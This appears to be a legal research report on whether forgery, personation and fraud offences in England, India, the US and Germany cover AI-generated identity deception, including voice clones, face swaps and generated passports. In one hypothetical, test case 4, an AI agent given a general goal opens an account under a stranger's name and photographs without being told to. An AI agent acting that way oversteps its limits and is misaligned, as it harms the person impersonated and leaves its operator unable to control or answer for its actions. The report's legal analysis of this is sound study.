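# Do existing forgery and impersonation offences cover AI-generated identity deception?

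## The harms, four test cases and the parts of an offence

In most countries, the statutes that define forgery, impersonation, identity theft and fraud predate the software that now makes it easy to create a false identity. England and Wales rely chiefly on a forgery statute of 1981 and a fraud statute of 2006. India's offences come from the Penal Code of 1860, and the code that replaced it in 2024 kept much of its wording. The United States made identity theft a federal crime in 1998. None of these legislatures had in mind a program that can copy a stranger's voice from a short recording. Prosecutors have to decide case by case whether the statutes' wording covers such programs and the people who use them, and lawmakers have to know this before they add to the law.

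Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI to look like a genuine record or message. They are popularly called "deepfakes", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake" that dates from around 2017. Much of this material deceives nobody. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, cites a count in which 98% of unauthorised deepfakes online in 2023 were pornographic. Such images harm the women they depict even if no viewer believes they are real. Identity deception is a narrower harm, in which a person or an automated system accepts a false identity as true and somebody loses money, standing or security as a result.

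### What the tools can do

A voice-cloning system takes a short recording of a speaker, derives a numerical description of the voice, and reads out any text in that voice. A related technique, voice conversion, turns one person's speech into another's. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model that anyone can download and that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Commercial services can control who uses them, but Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025) found that four of six popular products lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the researchers needed only publicly available audio of the speaker and that four of the services were free.

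Listeners catch many fake recordings, though fewer than they might expect. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people sort clips into real and fake. They spotted 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, and they wrongly rejected more than a third of the genuine recordings. These volunteers were playing a detection game, whereas someone who picks up the phone and hears a relative in trouble has had no warning that the voice might be fake.

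Sounding human is also different from sounding like a particular person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time for a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, 69% for two genuine recordings of one speaker, and 26% for two different people. In an earlier experiment, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), the median listener accepted the clone as the real speaker in 83.3% of trials. But the median listener also matched genuine recordings perfectly, so the higher figure probably reflects easier material more than better clones.

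Face swapping lays one person's face over another's in recorded or live video. Live swaps still tend to rely on two neural networks trained against each other, one producing fakes and the other learning to detect them, according to Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate* (2026). Newer video generators start from visual noise and remove it step by step to produce a scene that matches a written description or a starting picture. In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second muted clips of people speaking to a camera or an audience. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips, barely better than chance, and 76.0% of the real ones. Longer clips with sound would have given them more evidence to judge by. Still photographs are no easier to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) gathers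 nine studies of fake faces, five of which found untrained people close to chance on high-quality fakes.

Fake identity documents have more mixed origins. The best-known supplier was OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its Ukrainian founder, Yuriy Nazarenko, told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he first altered passport scans by hand, spending up to a week on a good one. He then made templates, built a site that filled in the customer's details automatically, and added generative AI only when it became widely available. Customers could choose between a flat scan and what looked like a snapshot of the document lying on a table. They could buy up to 1,000 at a time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), which puts total output at 10,000 or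 more.

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, had already guessed that forgeries depended mostly on templates. Vinogradov tried public image generators and judged that they copied the look of a document but not the printing methods and materials that an expert would check. This was one examiner's reading of selected examples, and the paper did not measure how many would pass a bank's system. A bank that asks only for a photograph never handles the plastic or the ink. Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, found that at security-minded settings even the strongest public detection models passed more than a quarter of synthetic ID cards of a kind not previously shown to them. A fraudster can hold a printed or on-screen forgery up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed a file straight into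 the system. Live face swaps also bypass the camera, through software that imitates a webcam.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks, such as opening accounts and sending messages, with little or no human direction at each step. In a typical design, a language model receives a goal, issues a command to a browser or another program, takes in the result and issues the next command, until the task is finished or fails. The operator is the person or company that sets the agent running. Romero-Moreno likens older deepfakes to masks and agents to a brain, because an agent can adjust a deception while it is under way. A person usually decides what a cloned voice will say, but it is possible that nobody decides what an agent will say.

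### Real people and invented people

All of these tools can either copy a real person or invent one, and the technical difference is slight. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested clones of specific speakers alongside artificial voices with no human counterpart. The video generators in DF26 could create a person to match a written description or animate a real speaker from the first frame of a real video. The animated videos of real speakers were generally harder to detect. With one free model, LTX 2.3, viewers identified only 25.2% of them as fake, about the rate at which they mistook genuine footage for fake.

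Whether a deceiver copies a real person or invents one can be legally decisive. Copying a real person creates two possible victims, the person deceived and the person whose face, voice or name the deceiver uses. Inventing a person leaves only the first. An offence whose wording requires "another person", or data belonging to one, therefore may not cover invented people, a problem that does not arise with an offence of plain deception.

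Many cases lie between the two. A synthetic identity belongs to no real person as presented. It may be wholly invented, or it may blend real and invented details, such as a real child's Social Security number and a made-up name. Romero-Moreno cites a forecast that blended identities will cost the British economy £4.2 billion by 2027, though the figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity checks. Voices can also be blended. Tang and Groh mixed pairs of speakers in varying proportions, and every listener heard the original speaker in some mixtures while none did in others. If a statute depends on whether a voice is a given person's, there is no obvious place to draw the line between these mixtures.

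### What a prosecutor has to prove

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is what the prosecution must prove a person did, including any circumstances or results in the offence's definition. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that must accompany it, which may be intention, knowledge, dishonesty or recklessness (unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of). Serious offences almost always require a mental element, though some minor ones do not. Someone who forwards a cloned recording of a politician, honestly believing it is genuine, may spread the deception as its maker hoped but commit no crime, because the mental element is missing.

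The prosecution must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt. English judges now usually tell juries that they must be sure, while American and Indian courts still use the older wording for the same standard. Even overwhelming evidence of one element, such as that the defendant sent a fake video, cannot make up for weak evidence of another, such as that the defendant knew it was fake.

Courts also read criminal statutes narrowly, a principle Americans call the rule of lenity. People should be able to find out beforehand what is forbidden, and legislatures, not judges, should create crimes. In 1931 the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane across state lines in McBoyle v. United States. The statute covered cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Although those words literally include an aeroplane,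 the Court held that people would take them to mean things that move on land. Congress added aircraft in 1945. The Supreme Court of India held in 1954 that where a penal provision has two reasonable readings, a court must lean towards the one that spares the accused. English judges had reasoned similarly in the nineteenth century.

Narrow reading has limits, however. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the highest English court, held that "bodily harm" in a statute of 1861 could include psychiatric illness, a meaning its Victorian drafters would hardly have imagined. The legislature's failure to foresee voice cloning is therefore no defence in itself. The test is whether the words it chose, in their ordinary sense, describe what the defendant did. If they do not, prosecutors cannot rely on a later statute, because all three systems refuse, as a rule, to punish an act that was not a crime when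 the person did it.

Four kinds of offence might cover AI-generated identity deception. Forgery is making or using a false document so that somebody will accept it as genuine. Personation is pretending to be someone else. The Indian Penal Code combined it with deception in the offence of cheating by personation, which several other countries inherited. Identity theft is the misuse of data that identify a particular person, such as a name, an account number or a fingerprint. Fraud is dishonest deception aimed at gaining something or causing somebody a loss.

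### Four test cases

This report compares the offences by applying them to the same four sets of facts, which are simplified from what people do with these tools or plausibly could do.

In test case 1, a fraudster clones a real person's voice and uses it to obtain money. The facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) are similar. David Anthony Sanchez posed online as the streamer N3ON and as N3ON's representative, and sent the organisers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-generated recording in which the streamer's voice confirmed that he would take part. They transferred about $260,000. Sanchez also set up false accounts and signed agreements in N3ON's name, as real offenders tend to do. Test case 1 leaves those out so that the cloned voice is the only means of deception.

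In test case 2, a customer submits a generated passport image to a bank's automated identity check. The person shown does not exist, the name and number are also invented, and no passport was ever printed. No employee looks at the image, so the customer has misled only software.

In test case 3, someone spreads a cloned voice or video of a real person to damage that person or mislead the public, without seeking money. Bosher's two examples are an automated call in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters to stay at home, and a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, backing a pro-Palestinian protest on Armistice Day. Khan later said that "we almost had serious disorder".

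In test case 4, an operator gives an AI agent a general goal, and the agent opens an account under a stranger's name and photographs without being told to. The operator may learn of this only afterwards, if at all. The stranger is a real person, unlike in test case 2, and this is the only one of the four cases in which no human chose to impersonate anybody.

### Three kinds of gap

"The law does not cover deepfakes" can mean several things. One is that the conduct falls outside the offence, as with McBoyle's aeroplane, where everyone knew what he had done but the words of the offence did not describe it. Test case 2 raises arguments of this sort, about whether an image file is a document and whether software can be deceived.

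In other cases the conduct fits the offence, but no person has the required state of mind. In test case 4, the agent did the acts but is not a person whom a court can convict, and the operator did not intend the acts.

The last kind is a failure of proof. The conduct is criminal and the person responsible is guilty, but the prosecution cannot show who that person is, or cannot show that the clip is fake. Nazarenko took payment in cryptocurrency, used aliases including "John Wick", and appeared before a New York judge only after Romania had extradited him. Technical evidence about the clip can also be unreliable. Müller and Choong's automated detector was right 94.5% of the time on voices, which still leaves about one error in twenty. On the DF26 videos, the best of nine detectors scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the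 failure to training on older face-swap footage. Retraining one detector on newer clips raised its score above 93 for three of the four commercial generators, which suggests that the evidence available to a court will depend on how recently the tool was updated. A guilty defendant may also claim that a real recording is a clone, and people who reject a third of genuine recordings may believe the claim.

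A legislature can close the first kind of gap by redefining the conduct. To close the second, it has to decide which person should be held responsible for what a machine did and how careless that person must have been. A new offence does little for the third, because prosecutors would still have to prove the same authorship and knowledge.

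## Forgery: whether a deepfake or a generated ID is a false document

Forgery in England carries up to ten years in prison under the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, which abolished the common-law offence. Under section 1, a person commits forgery by making a false instrument, intending that somebody will accept it as genuine and, as a result, act to their own or another person's prejudice. Sections 8, 9 and 10 define "instrument", "false" and "prejudice", and making a deepfake is forgery only if all three definitions are met.

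The crime is complete as soon as the instrument exists, even if nobody ever sees it, but the maker must have the intention at the moment of making it. Someone who clones a friend's voice as a joke, and only later thinks of using the clip to get money, has not committed forgery. Section 3 covers that person through the separate offence of using an instrument that one knows or believes to be false, which carries the same maximum sentence. Neither offence requires dishonesty. In *Forgery*, a chapter of a standard English textbook, Ormerod and Laird (2021) describe the case of Campbell, who endorsed a cheque in a fictitious name to help a con artist whose story she believed. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction because she had meant the bank to accept the false signature.

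### Recordings as instruments

Section 8 covers "any document, whether of a formal or informal character", and "any disc, tape, sound track or other device" that stores information by mechanical, electronic or other means. Parliament therefore brought recorded sound into forgery law long before voice cloning was possible. Strictly, the device is the phone or server that holds an audio file, not the file itself, but a saved voice note is stored information on any reading.

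Some recordings may still fall outside forgery law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, argued in 1973 that forgery law needed to protect only documents that carry two messages. A cheque conveys that it is a cheque and also instructs a banker to pay, whereas a celebrity's autograph conveys only that it is genuine. Ormerod and Laird reason similarly that a fake recording of Gladstone, the Victorian prime minister, is not a forgery if the maker sells it to collectors, because nobody will act on what the voice says. In 1914, however, a court accepted as a document a forged letter in which an employee supposedly asked an employer for money. A cloned voice note with the same request differs from that letter only in its medium.

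The two-message test is not in the Act, and its authority is uncertain. The Court of Appeal relied on it in a hacking case in 1987, but the House of Lords decided the appeal on another ground and left the point open. Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen had used other people's identification numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, British Telecom's online information service. Hacking was not yet a crime in itself, so prosecutors charged forgery. They argued that the part of the computer that briefly held the typed number and password had become a false instrument.

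In *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), Lord Brandon rejected the argument. He read "recorded" and "stored" as requiring the information to be preserved "for an appreciable time with the object of subsequent retrieval or recovery". Prestel's computer did not do this, because it checked the details and then wiped them. He also agreed with the Court of Appeal that there was no reason to regret the failure of a "Procrustean attempt" to fit these facts into an Act not designed for them. Parliament made hacking an offence two years later.

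The ruling makes live deception harder to prosecute as forgery. A fraudster who generates a clip, saves it and plays it down the telephone has a stored recording, but one who speaks through voice-conversion software may not, because the software changes each fragment of speech and discards it. The same applies to a face swap on a live video call. If the victim records the call, the victim has made the recording, and it is a true record of what came over the line. The offence may therefore cover only one of two frauds that sound identical to the victim.

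### When an instrument is false

Section 9 gives an exhaustive list of eight ways in which an instrument can be false. In six of them, the instrument purports to come from someone who did not make, authorise or alter it, or who did so in different terms. Paragraph (g) covers a false date, place or other circumstance of making, and paragraph (h) covers a supposed maker who never existed.

An ordinary lie in writing is not forgery. English lawyers say that a forgery must "tell a lie about itself", meaning that it must misrepresent its own origin and not just some fact in the world. An applicant who invents a degree in a letter she signs in her own name has lied, but she has not forged the letter. If she writes herself a reference in a former employer's name, the reference is a forgery, even if everything it contains about her is true.

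The House of Lords applied this idea strictly in R v More in 1987. More obtained a cheque made out to M.R. Jessell, opened a building society account as Mark Richard Jessell, and later signed a withdrawal form in that name. The Court of Appeal thought the form was false under paragraph (h) because Mark Richard Jessell did not exist. The Lords quashed the conviction because anybody reading the form would think it came from the person who had opened the account, and it did.

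The decision in *More* limits how far forgery covers invented people. Suppose a fraudster creates a face and voice for an imaginary woman called Anna, befriends someone online as Anna, and sends them voice notes in her voice. On the reasoning in *More*, Anna is an alias and the notes are not false instruments, because they come from the person the victim has been dealing with under that name. If the fraudster also generates a message from Anna's imaginary employer confirming her salary, paragraph (h) applies, because nobody has dealt with the victim as the employer. Ormerod and Laird think paragraph (h) has little use beyond cases like this.

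A second line of cases takes a broader view of what makes a document false. In R v Donnelly (1984), a jeweller wrote a valuation of jewellery that did not exist, as part of a plan to defraud insurers. He signed it himself, so it did not misstate its author. The Court of Appeal nonetheless held it false under paragraph (g), because it purported to follow an examination that could not have taken place. Ormerod and Laird object that, on this reasoning, a begging letter from someone falsely claiming to be homeless would also be a forgery, and they think Donnelly cannot be reconciled with More. Later courts disagreed about whether Donnelly was still good law.

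The Court of Appeal tried to settle this in *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 2000)*. A coach driver had tampered with his tachograph, the device that logs driving time, so that it showed another driver at the wheel while he was supposedly resting. The court followed *Donnelly* but confined it to documents that can properly be made only if certain circumstances exist. The chart was false because it could properly record a second driver only if there was one. Ormerod and Laird reply that a letter claiming a first-class degree can likewise be properly written only if the degree was awarded, so the court had not explained how its rule differs from punishing written lies.

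### A voice note from someone and a video of someone

A listener assumes that a voice note was made by the person whose voice they hear. If that person did not make it, the note is false in the same way as a letter with a forged signature. Test case 1 is therefore forgery under English law if the fraudster uses a saved clip, because the clip purports to come from the person whose voice it imitates and contains a request that will lose the victim money if they comply. Sanchez's fake recording of the streamer N3ON would be forgery for the same reasons.

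A deepfake video of someone is harder to treat as a false document. Viewers assume that a camera operator, often unknown, filmed the person, so the clip does not falsely name its maker. The same applies to the fake "leaked" audio of Sadiq Khan, because listeners were supposed to think that somebody had recorded him speaking. The fake Biden call, however, was presented as a message from Biden himself. A fake selfie video in which a chief executive tells staff to make a payment is also presented as the speaker's own message, as the voice notes are.

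If the Act covers a fake video of someone, it does so through the "circumstances" in paragraph (g). The prosecution has a respectable argument, which does not depend on Donnelly, that the clip is false about how it was made, as More requires, because viewers take it for camera footage of a real event when software produced it. The argument would not cover a video of a lookalike, because a camera did film that scene and only the identity of the person in it is false. The 2000 ruling might cover both, since nobody can properly make footage of Khan without Khan. English appeal judges do not appear to have ruled on any of this, and a trial judge would also have to decide whether a clip that contains no request or instruction is an instrument. Pennsylvania has avoided such questions by enacting a separate offence of digital forgery.

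### Harm that does not count as prejudice

A false recording is a forgery only if its maker intends prejudice, which section 10 defines narrowly. The maker must intend that somebody will lose property or a chance to earn or gain money, that somebody will gain financially at another's expense, or that a person will accept the instrument in connection with performing a duty. Courts under the older law convicted people who forged papers to free a prisoner or to join the police, and the reference to duty means such forgeries are still offences. The duty must be a legal one. The Law Commission gave a bogus party invitation, sent as a joke, as an example of something the offence should not cover.

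This defeats most versions of test case 3. If somebody had made the Biden call about an English election, the voters who stayed at home would have lost no property and broken no duty, because nobody in England has a legal duty to vote. A fake recording that provokes a disturbance will lead police officers to act in the course of their duties, but the prosecution would have to prove that its maker intended the police to rely on it. Damage to a reputation alone is not prejudice. Section 10 covers a clip that someone sends to an employer to stop a colleague getting a promotion, but not the same clip posted to humiliate the colleague in front of friends.

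### A passport image and a machine

In test case 2 the customer sends a generated passport image to an automated check. The offence depends on inducing "somebody" to accept a document. Under section 10, which Parliament wrote with forged cash cards in mind, inducing a machine to respond to an instrument as if it were genuine counts as inducing a person to accept it, and the act that follows counts as prejudicial.

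Ormerod and Laird doubt that the drafting achieves this. They read the subsections as requiring the machine to respond and a person then to do or omit something as a result, because everywhere else in the Act an "act or omission" is a human one. If they are right, the prosecution would need to show that the customer expected a bank employee to act at some point, which might be impossible at a bank that opens accounts without human involvement. They accept, though, that a court might be unwilling to let the offence fail for this reason. The absurdity that the Court of Appeal found in the Prestel case, where the false instrument and the deceived machine were the same piece of hardware, does not arise here because the passport image exists before the bank's software receives it.

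A generated passport is a false document even if its holder is invented, because it purports to come from a government that exists and did not make it. The customer cannot rely on *More*, because the passport is false about its issuer and not just about the name the customer uses with the bank.

The Act's offences of making and using a copy of a false instrument apply only if there was a false instrument to copy, and here nobody ever printed a passport. The prosecution must therefore show that the image is itself false. It could argue that the image purports to be a scan of a passport and that no scanning took place, or, for an OnlyFake-style picture, that it purports to be a photograph of an object on a table. Both arguments rely on paragraph (g), and the 2000 ruling supports them, since a scan of a passport requires a passport.

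Case law on transmitted documents is a little more helpful. In R v Ondhia (1998), the defendant created a false copy of a bill of lading, a receipt for shipped goods, and faxed it. The Court of Appeal upheld his forgery conviction even though the recipient would see only the fax. Ormerod and Laird consider making a false document to hold up to a webcam a clear case of forgery. They ask, without answering, whether the same applies if the document is electronic throughout and its maker emails it. A fraudster who prints a fake passport page and shows it to the bank's camera is therefore more clearly at risk of a forgery conviction than one who uploads a file.

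Passports also have their own legislation. In 2006 Parliament removed them from the 1981 Act's list of items that it is an offence merely to possess, and the Identity Documents Act 2010 now applies. Section 4 of that Act makes it an offence, again with a ten-year maximum, to have a false identity document intending to use it to establish personal information about oneself. The prosecution need not prove prejudice or address the argument about machines, but it must still persuade the court that the image is a document.

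### Indian forgery law

India's definitions cover a broader range of harm. Section 463 of the Penal Code covered a false document or electronic record made with intent "to cause damage or injury, to the public or to any person", as well as one made to support a claim, make someone part with property or commit fraud. The Code defined injury to include harm to reputation. Section 469 set a higher penalty, of up to three years in prison, for forgery that the maker intended to harm someone's reputation or knew was likely to be used for that purpose. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which replaced the Penal Code in July 2024, keeps these rules in sections 335 and 336.

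India's forgery offence has covered electronic records since 2000, when the Information Technology Act amended the Penal Code. The Act defines them to include an "image or sound stored, received or sent in an electronic form". This avoids most of the difficulty in the Prestel case, because a sound sent without being stored still qualifies. The definition also makes test case 2 simpler than in England. A passport image is an electronic record whatever it shows, and the customer intends the bank to believe that a government made or authorised it.

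On falsity, however, Indian law is narrower. Section 464, now section 335, has no equivalent of the English paragraph on circumstances. In the usual case, the accused must act dishonestly or fraudulently and intend people to believe that the record was made by, or with the authority of, somebody who did not make it. The cloned voice note in test case 1 and a fake robocall from a politician both meet that description. A fake video of someone does not, unless viewers are meant to think that the person shown made or approved it. The word "fraudulently" is a further obstacle in test case 3. In a 1962 case about a woman who had insured a car in her infant daughter's name, the Supreme Court held that defrauding requires both deceit and injury to the person deceived. The injury need not be financial, but a smear deceives the viewers and injures someone else.

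Delhi police faced these questions in India's best-known deepfake case. In November 2023 a video spread that appeared to show the actor Rashmika Mandanna entering a lift in a revealing outfit. Somebody had put her face on footage that Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media personality, had posted the month before. According to Udayavani's *Wanted to increase followers* (2024), police registered a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation, on 10 November. It cited Penal Code sections 465, which punished forgery, and 469, along with sections 66C and 66E of the Information Technology Act, which ThePrint describes as covering identity theft and violation of privacy.

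In January 2024 the police arrested Eemani Naveen, an engineering graduate from Andhra Pradesh who ran an Instagram fan page for Mandanna. The News Minute's *Andhra techie made Rashmika Mandanna’s deepfake for followers on fan page* reports that, according to police, he confessed to making the video to attract followers. Press reports do not show that any court has ruled on the forgery sections. Pandey's *Vijay Deverakonda-Rashmika Mandanna’s team files cyber complaint after KWK* describes a separate complaint by Mandanna's team in October 2026, about alleged harassment after a television appearance.

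The forgery sections fit these facts poorly. A clip of a woman walking into a lift does not purport to be Mandanna's own recording, so it is doubtful that Naveen made a false electronic record under section 464. As a fan seeking followers, he may also not have intended to harm her, though section 469 would be satisfied if he knew the video was likely to be used to harm her reputation. Police cite sections at the start of an investigation, before they know what they can prove, so their use of the forgery sections here is not evidence that forgery covers a face swap.

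### Who makes a file that a model generates

Under Indian law, only the person who makes a false document can be guilty of forging it, and generative AI makes it harder to say who that is. In *Sheila Sebastian versus R. Jawaharaj & Anr. Etc* (2018), an impostor posing as Doris Victor signed a power of attorney in favour of Jawaharaj, who used it to mortgage Victor's plot of land in Tamil Nadu for 50,000 rupees. The trial court convicted Jawaharaj of forgery, but the High Court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of India agreed. The judges held that causing a document to be made is different from making it, and that only the impostor, whom the police had never found, had made the power of attorney.

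Ayappan (2018), in *Sheila Sebastian v. R Jawaharaj*, argued that the court claimed to read section 464 strictly but in fact gave "making a false document" a colloquial meaning. The acquittal is also difficult to reconcile with an earlier ruling the court quoted, which said that a person makes a false document by executing a deed while falsely claiming the owner's authority. Jawaharaj had signed the mortgage deed as Victor's agent. The judges answered that the trial court had made no finding on this and that the prosecution had proved no link between Jawaharaj and the impostor, so the acquittal may have resulted as much from a poor investigation as from the maker rule.

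When someone generates a cloned voice, the maker could be the user, the company that trained the model or whoever runs the service. The court in Sheila Sebastian relied on an English judge's 1896 remark that making involves a conscious act, which rules out the model itself. The developer acted consciously, but usually with no particular recording in mind. The user typed the words and pressed the button, much like a person who prints a letter, so the user in test case 1 is the maker on any sensible reading.

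Liability is less clear when the service is automated. When Yuriy Nazarenko, who ran OnlyFake, was still altering passport scans by hand, he made the forgeries and his customers only caused him to make them, so under Sheila Sebastian the customers would have been protected. Once his website filled in the details automatically, the customer performed the last conscious act, although Nazarenko had designed the templates. Section 463 extends to a person who makes part of a document, so a court might treat both Nazarenko and the customer as makers, provided each intended someone to accept the result as genuine.

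Other offences make the question less important. India also punishes using a forged document as genuine, and its general rules on abetment cover people who help or instigate a forger. But the Penal Code defines a forged document as one made by forgery, so the Indian use offence requires a guilty maker. The English offence of using a false instrument requires only that the instrument be false and that the user know or believe it to be so. If nobody intended an AI agent to generate a particular document, a person who later uses it knowing it is false would commit the English offence but might escape the Indian one. Section 464 might still cover that person, because someone who "transmits" a false electronic record can also count as making it. Sheila Sebastian concerned paper deeds, so the court did not need to consider that word.

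### Forgery offences written for data

Some legislatures have drafted forgery offences specifically for computer data. Article 7 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires members to punish people who intentionally and without right enter, alter, delete or suppress data to produce inauthentic data that others will treat as authentic "for legal purposes", whether or not a human can read the data. The United Kingdom, the United States and Germany have joined the treaty, but India has not. The treaty's explanatory report defines authenticity, at a minimum, by who issued the data, not by whether their contents are true, which is also the starting point in More. Members may go further and protect the genuineness of the data.

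Germany had reached a similar position in 1986. Section 267 of its Criminal Code punishes people who make or use a false document to deceive others in legal dealings. German courts understand a document as a lasting statement that identifies its author and can serve as proof, and computer data did not fit that description well. The legislature therefore added section 269, which punishes people who store or alter data so that the data would amount to a false document if someone could perceive them directly. Section 270 treats interfering with data processing as equivalent to deceiving a person, so no human needs to be deceived.

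However, the German test keeps the limits of the paper offence. German lawyers have generally required a document to be readable by eye, so it is doubtful whether cloned speech qualifies. The courts also do not ordinarily treat a recognisable photocopy as a document, so an obvious scan of a non-existent passport may be hard to bring within the offence in Germany as well. Legislation written for data covers digital files, but it does not settle whether a picture of a document counts as a document.

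### OnlyFake and what a guilty plea settles

In the United States, general forgery offences are mostly state law. Many states have drawn on the Model Penal Code of 1962, which defines forgery as making a writing that "purports to be the act of another" without that person's authority, in order to defraud or injure anyone. "Writing" includes any method of recording information. A saved voice clone in test case 1 easily fits this definition, and a fake message from a politician in test case 3 may fit too, because an intention to injure is enough. State courts may disagree about whether damage to a reputation or an election is an injury.

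Fake identity documents also fall under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1028, which makes it a crime to produce or transfer a false identification document knowingly and without authority. The definition covers documents of a kind commonly accepted as identification that appear to come from a government but do not. The person named on the document need not exist. Test case 2 therefore depends only on whether an image file is a "document".

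The statute's wording supports arguments on both sides. One provision refers to "the transfer of a document by electronic means", which makes little sense if documents are always physical. Another lists computer files and templates among "document-making implements", which suggests that Congress saw a file as the tool and the printed card as the document. The prosecution could answer that a file can be either, depending on its use, and that banks now routinely accept images as identification.

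Nazarenko's case might have produced a ruling on whether a digital image of an ID is a false document, but in February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, authentication features and information. The offence carried a maximum sentence of 15 years, and he agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The U.S. Department of Justice described the case as among the first ever prosecutions over digital fake IDs. OnlyFake offered driving licences for all fifty states, American passports and Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. The department's announcement calls these products both "Digital Fake IDs" and "fake photos of identification documents", two phrases that reflect the competing views of what an image file is.

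According to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*, the judge decided in June 2026 that the year the site's creator had already spent in custody was punishment enough. Cox reports that he went into immigration detention after serving his sentence and was free and living in Asia by November.

The plea settles Nazarenko's own guilt. An American judge must find that the admitted facts amount to the crime before entering judgment on a guilty plea, so the court must at least have accepted that OnlyFake's business could violate the statute. But the finding follows a hearing at which neither side has reason to dispute the law, and it binds no other court. The charge also doesn't establish whether the images were themselves false identification documents. It is a charge of conspiracy, an agreement to commit an offence, and the statute prohibits producing false authentication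 features as well as complete false documents. These features are imitations of the seals, holograms and codes that governments use to show that a document is genuine. A court could conclude that copying them into an image is a crime without deciding whether the image as a whole is an identification document.

A case against a customer who uploaded one generated picture of a passport would be a better test. If the government charged the customer with producing a false identification document, the defence could argue that a picture of a passport that never existed is not a passport, and the judge would have to decide the point without guidance from Nazarenko's case.

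## Personation: whether someone pretended to be another person

Forgery requires a document, which is why live voice conversion and uploaded passport images are so difficult to prosecute as forgery. Personation requires only that someone pretend to be another person, so it does not matter whether a cloned voice came from a saved file or from software that altered the fraudster's speech during the call. Personation also begins later than forgery. An unused cloned recording on a laptop may already be a forgery, but nobody has committed personation with it until someone plays or sends it.

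England and Wales have no general offence of personation. Parliament created one in 1874, the year the Tichborne claimant, a butcher who had posed as the missing heir to a baronetcy, was jailed for perjury. It repealed the offence in the Theft Act 1968. Narrower offences remain, such as impersonating a police officer or voting as somebody else, and the voting offence expressly covers dead or fictitious voters. In other cases, prosecutors rely mainly on fraud. India kept the general offence created by its colonial Penal Code.

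### Cheating by personation in India

Under *Section 319 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, formerly section 416 of the Penal Code, the prosecution must prove that the accused committed the ordinary offence of cheating and did so by personation.

Under section 318 of the *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, a person can cheat someone by deceiving them in two ways. The accused may fraudulently or dishonestly induce the victim to hand over property or let someone keep it, or may intentionally induce the victim to do or omit something that causes, or is likely to cause, "damage or harm to that person in body ...". The second form does not require any loss of money. Someone who imitates a dead man's voice and persuades his widow to cross the country to meet him may have cheated her, because the journey is likely to harm her mentally. But "that person" means the person deceived, so damage to the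 reputation of the person imitated does not count.

Under section 319, a person can commit personation by pretending to be some other person, knowingly substituting one person for another, or representing that somebody is a person they are not. Under an explanation to the section, the individual personated may be "a real or imaginary person". In one illustration, a man cheats by pretending to be a rich banker of the same name, so his lie is about which person he is, not what he is called. Falsely claiming a status is ordinary cheating under section 318, which gives the example of a man who pretends to be in the Civil Service, because he has not claimed to be any other individual.

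The maximum sentence is five years, up from three under the Penal Code, according to ApniLaw's *Section 319 BNS*. *Section 66D of The Information Technology Act, 2000* separately punishes anyone who cheats by personation "by means of any communication device or computer resource" with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. Since 2024, this offence has had a lower maximum sentence than the general one. The *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2009) defines a communication device to include mobile phones and anything else that sends text, video, audio or images, so an ordinary phone call is enough. Section 66D does not define cheating by personation, so courts must take the meaning from the general code.

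Singapore and Malaysia inherited the same Penal Code and still have cheating by personation at section 416, with the same rule about imaginary people. Their definitions of cheating are wider than India's because the deception need not be the sole or main reason the victim acted, and the resulting harm may fall on "any person". A listener who believes a fake recording of a politician and forwards it harms the politician's reputation. If the maker intended listeners to forward it, the maker may have cheated under the Singaporean and Malaysian definitions, but not under India's.

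### Indian cases

In July 2023 police in Kozhikode, a city in Kerala, began investigating what they believed was the first fraud in India to use a deepfake. A man posing as Venu Kumar sent old photographs to Kumar's friend Radhakrishnan, a 74-year-old retiree, and then video-called him using Kumar's face and voice. Business Today's *Former Coal India employee robbed of Rs 40,000 through deepfake call scam* (2023) says Radhakrishnan was sceptical at first but sent 40,000 rupees, about $490, for what he thought was a relative's surgery. When the caller asked for another 35,000 rupees, Radhakrishnan rang Kumar on the number he already had and discovered the fraud.

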